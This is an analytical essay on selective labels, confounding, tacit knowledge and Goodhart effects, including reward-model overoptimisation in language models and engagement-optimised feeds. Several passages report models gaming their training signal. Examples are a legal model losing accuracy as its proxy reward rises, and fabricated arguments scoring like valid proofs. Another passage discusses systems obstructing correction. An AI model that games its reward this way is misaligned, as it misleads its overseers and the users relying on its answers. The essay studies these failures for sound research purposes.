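De-Arteaga and colleagues instead use cases on which experts almost always agree. They studied a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county's data include whether a child was placed outside the home within 730 days, but only for reports that a worker chose to investigate. The researchers first train a model to predict the workers' decisions. If it gives a report less than a 5 per cent chance of investigation, they add that report to the training data, labelled as though the child had not needed placement.

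This method assumes that experts who agree are right. If they share a prejudice or a mistaken belief, the method turns it into training data. Adding these labels to the county's data on 83,311 reports about 47,305 children made no difference to overall measured performance, probably because workers confidently rejected few reports. The labels helped more in a second test, for which the researchers altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly rejected many reports. A model trained only on observed outcomes did poorly on those reports, and the extra labels largely corrected it. Because the researchers made the experts right by construction, this test shows what the method can do when its assumption holds but provides no evidence that it does hold.

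The hotline workers also consider a broader range of harms than placement outside the home. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that using the workers' confident decisions as labels could bring some of those concerns back into the model. But the model then predicts a mixture of placement and professional opinion, which is harder to verify.

As the paper acknowledges, expert agreement does not solve the problem of unmeasured factors. When such a factor leads experts to treat similar-looking cases differently, those cases never qualify for an added label. For example, the cases of the 100 defendants with identical files don't qualify, because the judge released only half of the defendants.

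Differences between decision-makers can help with those defendants. Suppose the original judge is judge A, and judges B and C also each see 100 defendants with the same files and the same mix of family support.

| Judge | Released with support | Released without support | Failures among those released | Possible failure rate if all 100 were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 5 | 7 | 7–57% |
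| B | 50 | 10 | 10 | 10–50% |
| C | 50 | 40 | 25 | 25–35% |

Chen and colleagues treat the assignment of judges as an "instrumental variable", meaning something that affects who gets released but has no other connection with the outcome. With two judges, their formula for the failure rate reduces to:

extra failures under the more lenient judge / extra releases under the more lenient judge

Comparing A with B gives (10 − 7) / (60 − 50), or 30 per cent, which is correct. Comparing A with C gives (25 − 7) / (90 − 50), or 45 per cent, which is much too high. The formula works for B because the ten extra defendants B released came equally from the two groups, as the full 100 do. C released 40 more defendants than A, and 35 of them had no family support.

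An exact answer therefore requires that differences in leniency between judges be unrelated to any unmeasured factor that affects the outcome. This is a demanding assumption when the judges can see that factor. A researcher with only the files could not tell which comparison to trust, and Chen and colleagues themselves call the conditions for an exact answer overly strong.

A researcher can avoid this assumption by accepting a range instead of a single number. The last column of the table shows the simplest version. Judge A jailed 50 defendants who, if released, might all have appeared in court or all have failed to, so the overall failure rate is between 7 and 57 per cent. Judge C jailed only ten, which narrows the range to between 25 and 35 per cent. Since all three judges see the same kind of defendant, C's range applies to A's defendants too. Chen and colleagues derive the tightest ranges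 that such data allow and train models to perform well across them. Their approach still requires judges to be assigned effectively at random, and the ranges stay wide if every judge is strict.

Further assumptions can narrow the range even with one judge. If we assume that the defendants A jailed were between one and four times as likely to fail as those she released, the overall rate must be between 14 and 35 per cent. The true rate of 30 per cent lies inside that range. A researcher can't get the figure of four from the records, but can report how the conclusion changes as that figure changes. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes related work by Rambachan and co-authors that derives ranges for an algorithm's performance under various restrictions on how people were selected.

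Liu and colleagues ask whether another algorithm could be more accurate for each of two groups without being less fair. They consider every set of missing outcomes compatible with the records, and assume nothing about how the decision-makers chose. Sometimes they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whichever set is true. A regulator might then be able to reject the existing algorithm without learning its true error rate.

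This result applies when accuracy means the share of wrong decisions and fairness means that the two groups receive favourable decisions at similar rates. For other measures, Liu and colleagues get exact results only by assuming that outcomes are missing at random, which would be false for the judge who can see a defendant's family. Their preliminary draft does not yet include empirical applications, so it is unclear how often real records will be informative enough to reject an algorithm.

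### Copying an expert who can see more

A system that imitates people learns directly from their actions, so it does not need recorded outcomes. But it has a similar problem if those people were responding to something missing from its data, like the alarm the support agent heard in a caller's voice. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (Venkatesh and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the example of medical records that contain each patient's treatment and outcome but omit the symptom severity, early warning signs or clinical intuition that led the doctor to choose the treatment.

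In a hypothetical example, patients have identical charts, but half are severely ill and half mildly ill. The doctor can tell which are which by looking.

| Patient | Recovers with the drug | Recovers without the drug | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 70% | 40% | Drug |
| Mildly ill | 90% | 95% | No drug |

The doctor makes the best choice for both groups, and 82.5 per cent of her patients recover. A system that learns to imitate her is trained on identical charts, half of them followed by the drug. If it reproduces that behaviour, it matches her prescribing rate exactly but gives the drug to a random half of each group, and about 74 per cent of patients recover.

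A system that learns from the recorded outcomes does even worse. In the records, 70 per cent of patients who took the drug recovered, compared with 95 per cent of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. The system stops prescribing it, and recovery falls to 67.5 per cent. The best policy for a system that cannot see the patients would be to give everyone the drug. Then 80 per cent would recover, but neither system would find this policy from these records.

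This is the asthma problem again, except that the records now include the treatment but omit the reason for it. Researchers call this confounding. An unmeasured factor affects both the action and the result, so the association between them differs from the effect of the action.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos study this problem in offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns a sequence of decisions from a fixed set of past records. Their method uses other information in the records as clues to the unmeasured factor. If severity is unrecorded, for example, how often a nurse checked on the patient might be a clue. These clues are called "proxy variables", which are unrelated to a proxy for a target. If they meet certain mathematical conditions, the system can work out the expected result of an action without observing the factor. Roughly, the clues must follow a different pattern for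 each state of the factor, so nurse visits would be useless if nurses checked on severe and mild patients equally often. The paper demonstrates the method on a numerical example, which gives little indication of how often ordinary medical records would contain good enough clues.

The same reasoning applies to a system trained on logs of office work or software development, but the medical example does not show how large the effect would be there.

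### Knowledge that people do not write down

In the examples so far, somebody could have added the missing fact to the file. Some of what experts know would be harder to add. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a keynote address on software engineering, Shaw (2026) distinguishes implicit from tacit context. A person could in principle infer implicit context from other material, such as old notes and conversations. Tacit context is undocumented, and the people who rely on it are often unaware that they do.

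Shaw recalls visiting a chemical plant that had just installed a central control room that displayed data from the whole plant. The room gave the company less control than expected. Experienced operators had been walking around the plant and anticipating problems from a changed sound or a whiff of oil, and those who sat in the control room no longer noticed these signals. A system trained on the control-room data would also have lacked them. This is one engineer's recollection of one plant, so it shows that such knowledge can matter but not how often it does.

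Software provides somewhat more systematic evidence. Shaw reports that several papers at a 2026 conference on software architecture used AI to reconstruct the design of a program from its code. The tools mostly recovered the modules and the connections between them, but mostly failed to recover the abstractions that had led the designers to that structure. This fits the idea that code preserves what engineers decided better than why they decided it. But the tools may instead have been too weak to infer reasons that could be found in the code, and the results as Shaw summarises them do not show which explanation is right.

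Shaw claims more broadly that knowledge critical to human judgement is only faintly represented in AI models because it leaves so few traces in digital records. This is a reasonable conjecture, but her category of implicit context allows for some of that knowledge to be recovered. A model with access to a company's messages as well as its code would have more to work with. The New York bail study also gives no reason to think that every unrecorded judgement is worth recovering. The amount an AI system loses by lacking tacit knowledge probably varies a great deal from one job to another, and neither the plant example nor the conference papers measure that loss.

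Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose to learn a professional's methods by observing their work and recording their corrections. They acknowledge that many accounts of how an expert thinks will fit any finite set of observations. In a small pilot with 40 to 60 prompts in each test, a language model that could search a collection of professional material scored an average of 0.717 out of 1. After they organised that material into explicit descriptions of method and style, the average rose to 0.957.

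This improvement is weak evidence about tacit knowledge. Another language model assigned the scores before any human had checked the answers. Weber and Taneja, who work for a company developing the approach, report no confidence intervals. The descriptions could cover only what the professional had already put into words, so an answer might match them closely and still miss something the professional would have noticed in the room.

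Asking experts to write more down has a similar limit. Shaw describes a 1995 report by Garlan and colleagues, who tried to build a system from reusable software components. The components' programmers had tried in good faith to document them, but several components were each written to control the program's main loop, which only one of them could do. Their programmers did not document this because they did not know it would conflict with anyone else's work.

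## Why can optimising an incomplete measure make things worse?

A hospital that ranks patients by predicted cost makes mistakes, but it is only predicting costs and need not raise them. A system that acts to raise a recorded number can do further damage, because raising it may use up things that people value but nobody recorded. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which this must happen.

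### A model of omitted attributes

In their model, the state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people value. Raising any attribute increases utility, U, but also increases the total cost, which has to stay within a budget. Each attribute i has a minimum value, bᵢ. The designer gives the system a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L), and the system gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

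The proxy may measure its J attributes perfectly. The trouble comes entirely from what it leaves out.

Theorem 1 covers a system that settles into some final state, s*. For every omitted attribute k,

s*ₖ = bₖ

Every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one ended above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the system would not have finished optimising.

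Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can sum to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers choose A + B as the proxy.

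To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system uses the whole budget and keeps A equal to B and C equal to D.

| A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises with each row of the table, while utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting value. At first, A gains more than C loses. Raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, and taking those units from C lowers C only from 7 to about 6.8. By the third row, C loses more than A gains. Raising A from 7 to 7.07 uses 1 unit, and taking that unit from C lowers C from 1 to 0.

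Optimising an incomplete proxy can still leave people better off than before. If the platform started at 1 on every attribute, with most of its budget unused, utility would rise from 4 to 14.1 even though diversity and well-being fell to zero. A proxy that included three of the four attributes would lead to a utility of 17.3, above the original 16 but below the best possible 20.

### How far can utility fall?

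The floors in this example keep utility from falling below zero. Theorem 2 gives the conditions for losses of any size.

Another invented example has one measured attribute, x, and one omitted attribute, y. Utility is x + y and the budget is 8 units. Setting either attribute to a positive level z uses z + z²/2 units, so each further point uses more than the last. A negative level z uses z units, which is a negative amount, so each point that y drops below zero frees one unit.

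| x (in the proxy) | y (omitted) | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | −4 | 0 |
| 6 | −16 | −10 |
| 10 | −52 | −42 |

The system always gains something by lowering y further, so it stops only when y reaches its floor. Until then, the loss in utility keeps growing. With a floor of −4, utility ends at 0, and with a floor of −52, it ends at −42.

Theorem 2 generalises this. Its condition is that, for every utility level u, the set

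{s : cost(s) ≤ budget and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, then for every u, every proxy that leaves something out and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that

if bₖ < B, utility ends at or below u

The proof starts with all the possible states with utility of at least u. This set is compact, so one of these states has the highest proxy value. If attribute k has room to fall from there, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy. The proxy value would then be higher than in any state with utility of at least u. A system that keeps raising the proxy eventually exceeds the highest proxy value among those states, and utility is then below u. Conversely, if the condition fails, there is some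 incomplete proxy that a system could push to its limit while utility kept returning to a fixed level.

Loss can grow without limit only if the measure omits an attribute that can keep falling. A feed's diversity cannot drop below one kind of item, so losing all of it does limited direct damage. It is less clear how far a community's well-being can fall.

### Selecting on a noisy score

A proxy can also fail when it includes everything people value but contains errors. This is called regressional Goodhart. It is usually mild, but it can be more serious if very large errors are common enough. In a made-up example, a company scores many options and keeps those with the highest scores. Each score is the option's target value plus an error. Half of the options have a target value of 10 and the other half have 0. To score at least 20, a good option needs an error of at least 10 and a poor one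 needs an error of at least 20. The table compares normally distributed errors (standard deviation 5) with power-law errors, for which the chance of an error of x or more is 1/x³ (for x of at least 1).

| Minimum score | Average target, normal errors | Average target, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 110 | 10.0 | 5.7 |

Under the normal curve, an error of 20 is about 700 times rarer than an error of 10, so hardly any poor options get through. Under the power law, it is only 8 times rarer. If the minimum score is raised to 110, a good option needs an error of 100 and a poor one needs an error of 110. Under the power law, the larger error is only 1.3 times rarer, so passing is weak evidence of quality. Fewer than one option in a million scores that high, but an automated search can easily check more than a million options.

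Heavy-tailed errors do little harm if the target has an even heavier tail. Suppose the chance of a target value of x or more is 1/x³ and the chance of an error that large is 1/x⁴. A score near 100 is then about 100 times more likely to come from a high target value than from a large error. If we swap the two formulas, a large error becomes the more likely cause by about the same factor.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak Goodhart effect, in which further selection stops helping, from a strong one, in which it does harm. It also offers a very rough rule for when selection starts to do harm if errors are heavy-tailed. If the score and the target have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 per cent of options may be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When the target also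 has a fairly heavy tail, the harm can begin only at much stricter levels of selection.

In the table, severe selection wastes effort but never does worse than picking at random, because the errors are unrelated to the target. It can do worse only if the two are related. The same paper constructs a case in which errors average zero and have the same spread at every target value, but extreme errors are most common among the worst options. As selection gets stronger, the expected target value falls without limit.

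The paper also simulates a recommender whose designers underestimate how much the content changes users' preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, results on the designers' test had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. The version with the best test result scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539. This shows that choosing the version with the best test result can lead to a very poor outcome even when the correlation is high. The simulated user is extremely simple, so the result doesn't show how often this happens, and I would not assume that it describes any real platform.

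### The reward-model experiments of 2022

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by three OpenAI researchers, describes the best-known experiments on this problem in language models, the ones mentioned earlier that replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers used 90 per cent of the pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

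The researchers used reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. They measured how far each method's outputs had moved from the original model's using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10.

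With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these formulas:

- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

α represents the early gains and β the later damage. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, then found that it still fitted for n up to 60,000.

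Larger proxy models and more training data both gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

The researchers point out that independent, normally distributed noise could not have produced these curves, since the gold score would then have kept rising with the proxy. They attribute the curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, and note their resemblance to those of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The resemblance is only partial, because the proxy models read the same text as the gold model. They had access to everything that determined the true score, and fell short because of their size and limited data. The experiment also leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what people want, which the researchers call its main limitation.

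Some developers train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgements as the true score, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. Correcting for answer length did not solve overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### What newer experiments found

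*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeats the 2022 design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The study varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each proxy could reach. This peak grew slowly, roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by about 40 per cent. The pattern held when simulated noise changed a third of the labels. The study did not test it with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

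Another recent experiment is closer to the problem of omitted attributes. Developers increasingly train models against a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and such a list can always leave something out. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run in which the model was tested on questions unlike those in training. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 per cent. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

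A legal model deteriorated much sooner. *Better Call Reward* (2026) gives results for the first tenth of a training run, on 84 test questions:

| Training step | Divergence from original model | Proxy reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.001 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.002 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.007 | −0.088 | 33% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered wrong. Its answers were also 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

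*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers one explanation for such results, the "proxy compression" hypothesis. A score compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. This account closely resembles Theorem 1, with sound reasoning as the omitted attribute and computation as the limited resource, although nobody has shown that language models meet the theorem's assumptions.

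This rise and fall does not always happen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that always exceeds the true reward by the same amount. Such a proxy still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who describe conditions for steady improvement, for immediate decline, and for a decline followed by a recovery.

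The rubric experiments used models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. I think the newer results together make it hard to dismiss overoptimisation as a quirk of 2022 models. We can't tell from them how often developers of leading commercial systems train past the peak.

### How strong are the assumptions?

The theorems on omitted attributes assume that the system pushes its proxy to the limit and that raising one attribute must eventually lower another. Real systems often start with plenty of waste, like the version of the recommender with an unused budget. Attributes may also support each other. If advertisers leave a platform when its community falls apart, protecting well-being helps to maximise revenue. The model excludes this by assuming that raising any attribute always uses more of the budget.

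Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had similar doubts about *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). According to the meta-review, they were concerned that the results might not apply to current real-world settings and that the conditions were hard to interpret. The conference accepted the paper anyway. The meta-reviewer thought it turned a piece of accepted lore into something people could examine, which seems to me the right reason to value it.

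Moderate optimisation also often helps. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) simulated small decision problems with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. As optimisation increased, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. That figure depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it is not an estimate for deployed systems, but it is evidence that not every imperfect proxy eventually backfires.

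Optimising an incomplete measure may become more dangerous as systems become more capable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score only outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable system tends to cause a catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, a designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to make the objective safe. However, they also observe that most known examples of reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well, have been benign, and they prove that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

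In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation because they cannot know in advance when further optimisation will start to do harm. The researchers in the 2022 experiments could predict where the gold score would peak, but only by consulting the gold model. A developer whose proxy omits something important has no such model. I find the argument persuasive for omissions that nobody can measure, but weaker where developers can occasionally check the true outcome and stop when it begins to get worse.

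### Stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues propose a way to stop optimising a proxy without observing the true reward. Suppose a system controls two quantities, x and y. Neither can be negative, and their sum cannot exceed 6. The true reward is 2x + y and the proxy is x + 2y.

Starting from zero, the system raises the proxy fastest by increasing y twice as quickly as x. It reaches the limit at x = 2 and y = 4, where the proxy is 10 and the true reward is 8. From there, it can raise the proxy only by reducing x to increase y. At x = 0 and y = 6, the proxy is 12 and the true reward has fallen to 6.

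The stopping rule uses the angle between the two rewards' weights, drawn as arrows. For (2, 1) and (1, 2), this angle is about 37 degrees. The designer does not know the true reward's weights but must know a maximum for the angle, θ. The system stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change drops below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. In the example, the steepest rate is 2.24 and, with θ set to 37 degrees, sin θ is 0.6, so the threshold is 1.34. Along the limit the proxy gains only 0.71 per unit, so the system stops at the corner, with the true reward at 8.

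In the simulations this rule prevented every drop in true reward. It also reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any true reward within the permitted angle θ might fall. If the designer sets θ too low, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

### Limiting change

In the 2022 experiments, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* suggests increasing the permitted divergence with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons would justify the same additional divergence.

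How well a divergence penalty works also depends on the tails of the errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the errors are light-tailed, a model trained under a looser penalty can become arbitrarily good. If they are heavy-tailed, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

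A small divergence does not guarantee safety either. The legal model's accuracy dropped to 33 per cent while its divergence was still below 0.01. The 2022 paper warned that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a more direct limit, which is to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy then raises utility, because nothing else changes. In the recommender example, however, this can rule out all progress. At (1, 1, 7, 7), diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units, so revenue and engagement quality have no room to grow. If the platform instead started at (1, 1, 5, 5), it could use the spare budget to reach (5, 5, 5, 5), raising utility from 12 to 20.

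A designer who could list and monitor every omitted attribute would hardly need this protection, so researchers have tried to limit a system's overall effect on the world instead. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to remain difficult to do reliably.

### Revising the proxy

The last remedy is to change the proxy as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of budget spent on it. In the recommender, sensitivity is 0.5 for an attribute at level 1 and 0.07 for one at level 7. They prove that if the proxy contains the J most sensitive attributes and the system wastes no resources, any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises utility.

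At (1, 1, 7, 7), revenue and engagement quality are therefore the right proxy. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are equal and the designer should stop optimising. If the system has already reached (7, 7, 1, 1), the designer can switch the proxy to diversity and well-being, and utility will rise from 16 back to 20.

The assumption about waste matters because a system free to destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue could do so before anybody intervened. The only safe response would then be to switch it off immediately. The designer also has to react faster than the system changes the world, and the system must not obstruct the revision.

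The designer also needs some information about the omitted attributes, though perhaps not much. Well-being may be too hard to measure to include in a training objective, but an occasional survey could still show that it had fallen to a low level. Revising the objective is therefore more practical than writing a complete one at the start, at least when the losses are visible and reversible.

In language-model training, the closest equivalent is to collect fresh human comparisons and train a new reward model at intervals. The 2022 paper estimates that splitting the same total distance, d, into k rounds would add

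βd log k

to the gold score. With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10, for example, one round would leave the gold score at −1.5, and four rounds would bring it to 5.4. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers did not test. It also assumes that the new labels come from a source that can see everything that matters. Fresh comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes about what raters prefer, but if the raters cannot see an attribute, every new reward model will leave it out again.

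## Do clicks, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings show what users value?

Social media platforms and chatbot developers have far more data on what users do than on what they think. When somebody watches a video to the end or gives an answer a thumbs-up, it is natural to infer that they valued it. Economists call the assumption that people's choices show what they want "revealed preference". Engagement optimisation relies on this assumption when it selects whatever people are most likely to click, watch or respond to. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023).

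People sometimes choose things they do not want, so their choices may not show what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

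### One user with two preferences

Kleinberg and his co-authors model this as a user scrolling through a stream of items. "System 1" is the user's impulsive side, and "system 2" is the considered side, whose preferences the model treats as the user's real ones. Each item is worth v on average to system 2, and looking at it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could have done. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. With probability p, the item appeals to system 1 and the user automatically moves on to the next one, even if system 2 has had enough. They call p the content's "moreishness".

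A session therefore has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the user gains v − W per item. In the second, system 2 has lost interest but system 1 keeps scrolling, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and the user loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so a user who expects a negative net benefit doesn't open it. The table applies the formulas to five invented feeds, with v = 2 and W = 1.

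| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Still more moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Most moreish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (user quits) | 0 |

Suppose the platform runs an A/B test, showing each feed to a randomly chosen group of users and comparing what the groups do. The second and third feeds would both raise viewing from 5 items to 8, so the platform would have no reason to prefer one to the other. Yet the second makes users better off than the original feed does, and the third makes them worse off.

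If the platform kept increasing moreishness, viewing would rise steadily to 10 items and then drop to nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the drop to going "cold turkey" and suggest that it may explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the level that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

Moreish content is not always bad for people, because gripping material may also be more valuable. If v rises with moreishness in the example, so that v = 2 + 0.8p, then as p goes from 0 to 0.5, net benefit rises from 5 to 6 and viewing rises from 5 items to 6. Beyond that point, viewing keeps rising to about 13.6 items while net benefit falls to zero. A platform that compared its engagement figures with users' welfare early on would have found both rising.

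In this model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. Commercial motives may add to the problem, but removing them would not solve it. A charity that built a browser extension to re-rank people's feeds by their past activity could make the same mistake.

Return visits are somewhat more informative than viewing time, because system 2 decides whether to return. But they only show that a feed is better than no feed. The user in the example would keep returning to the third feed, because it still has a net benefit of 2.

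More data of the same kind may not help either. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but misperceives some of them. If the user mistakes half of all bad results for good ones, an option that is good 40 per cent of the time will seem good 70 per cent of the time. This user will behave exactly like one who sees accurately and has an option that really is good 70 per cent of the time. No amount of data on their choices alone would let an observer tell the two users apart.

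Biechy and colleagues show that an experiment can detect confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The system deliberately produces a run of bad results from the user's favourite option. An unbiased user will abandon the option, while a strongly biased one will keep choosing it. Both findings assume that people learn by a particular statistical rule. Few companies would want to give customers bad results on purpose, and asking users what they think is simpler.

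### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the platform's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then answered questions about the tweets from both sets, mixed together in random order. The study therefore compares two selections of tweets as judged by the same people, rather than two groups of people assigned to different feeds.

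The chronological feed is the baseline because people may choose to follow angry accounts. If they do, their chronological feed will be angry too, so any extra anger in the engagement feed comes from the ranking. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
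| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about their own political side | +0.08 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets: political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement ranking. For political tweets, users' behaviour therefore seems to conflict with their stated wishes. For tweets overall the two agree, though users said they preferred the engagement feed only very slightly. Readers felt a little happier after reading its tweets, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

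The researchers then simulated a third feed. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed.

However, the stated-preference feed was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this feed and the engagement feed. Asking people what they want can therefore correct one omission and leave another, since readers have little reason to ask for civil posts from people they disagree with. When the researchers broke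 ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side.

This simulation gives a limited idea of what a platform could do, because only twenty tweets were available to choose from, half of them picked for engagement. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and answering questions about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them. The study measured reactions to individual tweets at one moment, and Milli and colleagues warn that the effects on political feeling may not last.

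### Rankings that use other measures

Meta has since built a survey into its ranking of short videos on Facebook. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes the system. Each day the platform asks randomly selected users how well the video they just watched matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. A small model learns to predict the answers from the main ranking system's existing predictions, such as whether someone will like a video. It can then estimate an answer for the great majority of viewings, which have no survey response.

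In the survey, users said that only 48.3 per cent of the videos that Meta's previous rules had identified as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 per cent. In an A/B test with more than 10 million people, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ratings fell by 6.84 per cent and total engagement rose by 5.2 per cent.

If these company figures are right, a platform can sometimes improve stated satisfaction and engagement together. But the survey question was about interests, so someone who regrets watching an hour of football clips might truthfully give every clip a 5. Meta also presents better user retention as a success, and its results do not show what it would do if a survey favoured a feed that people used less.

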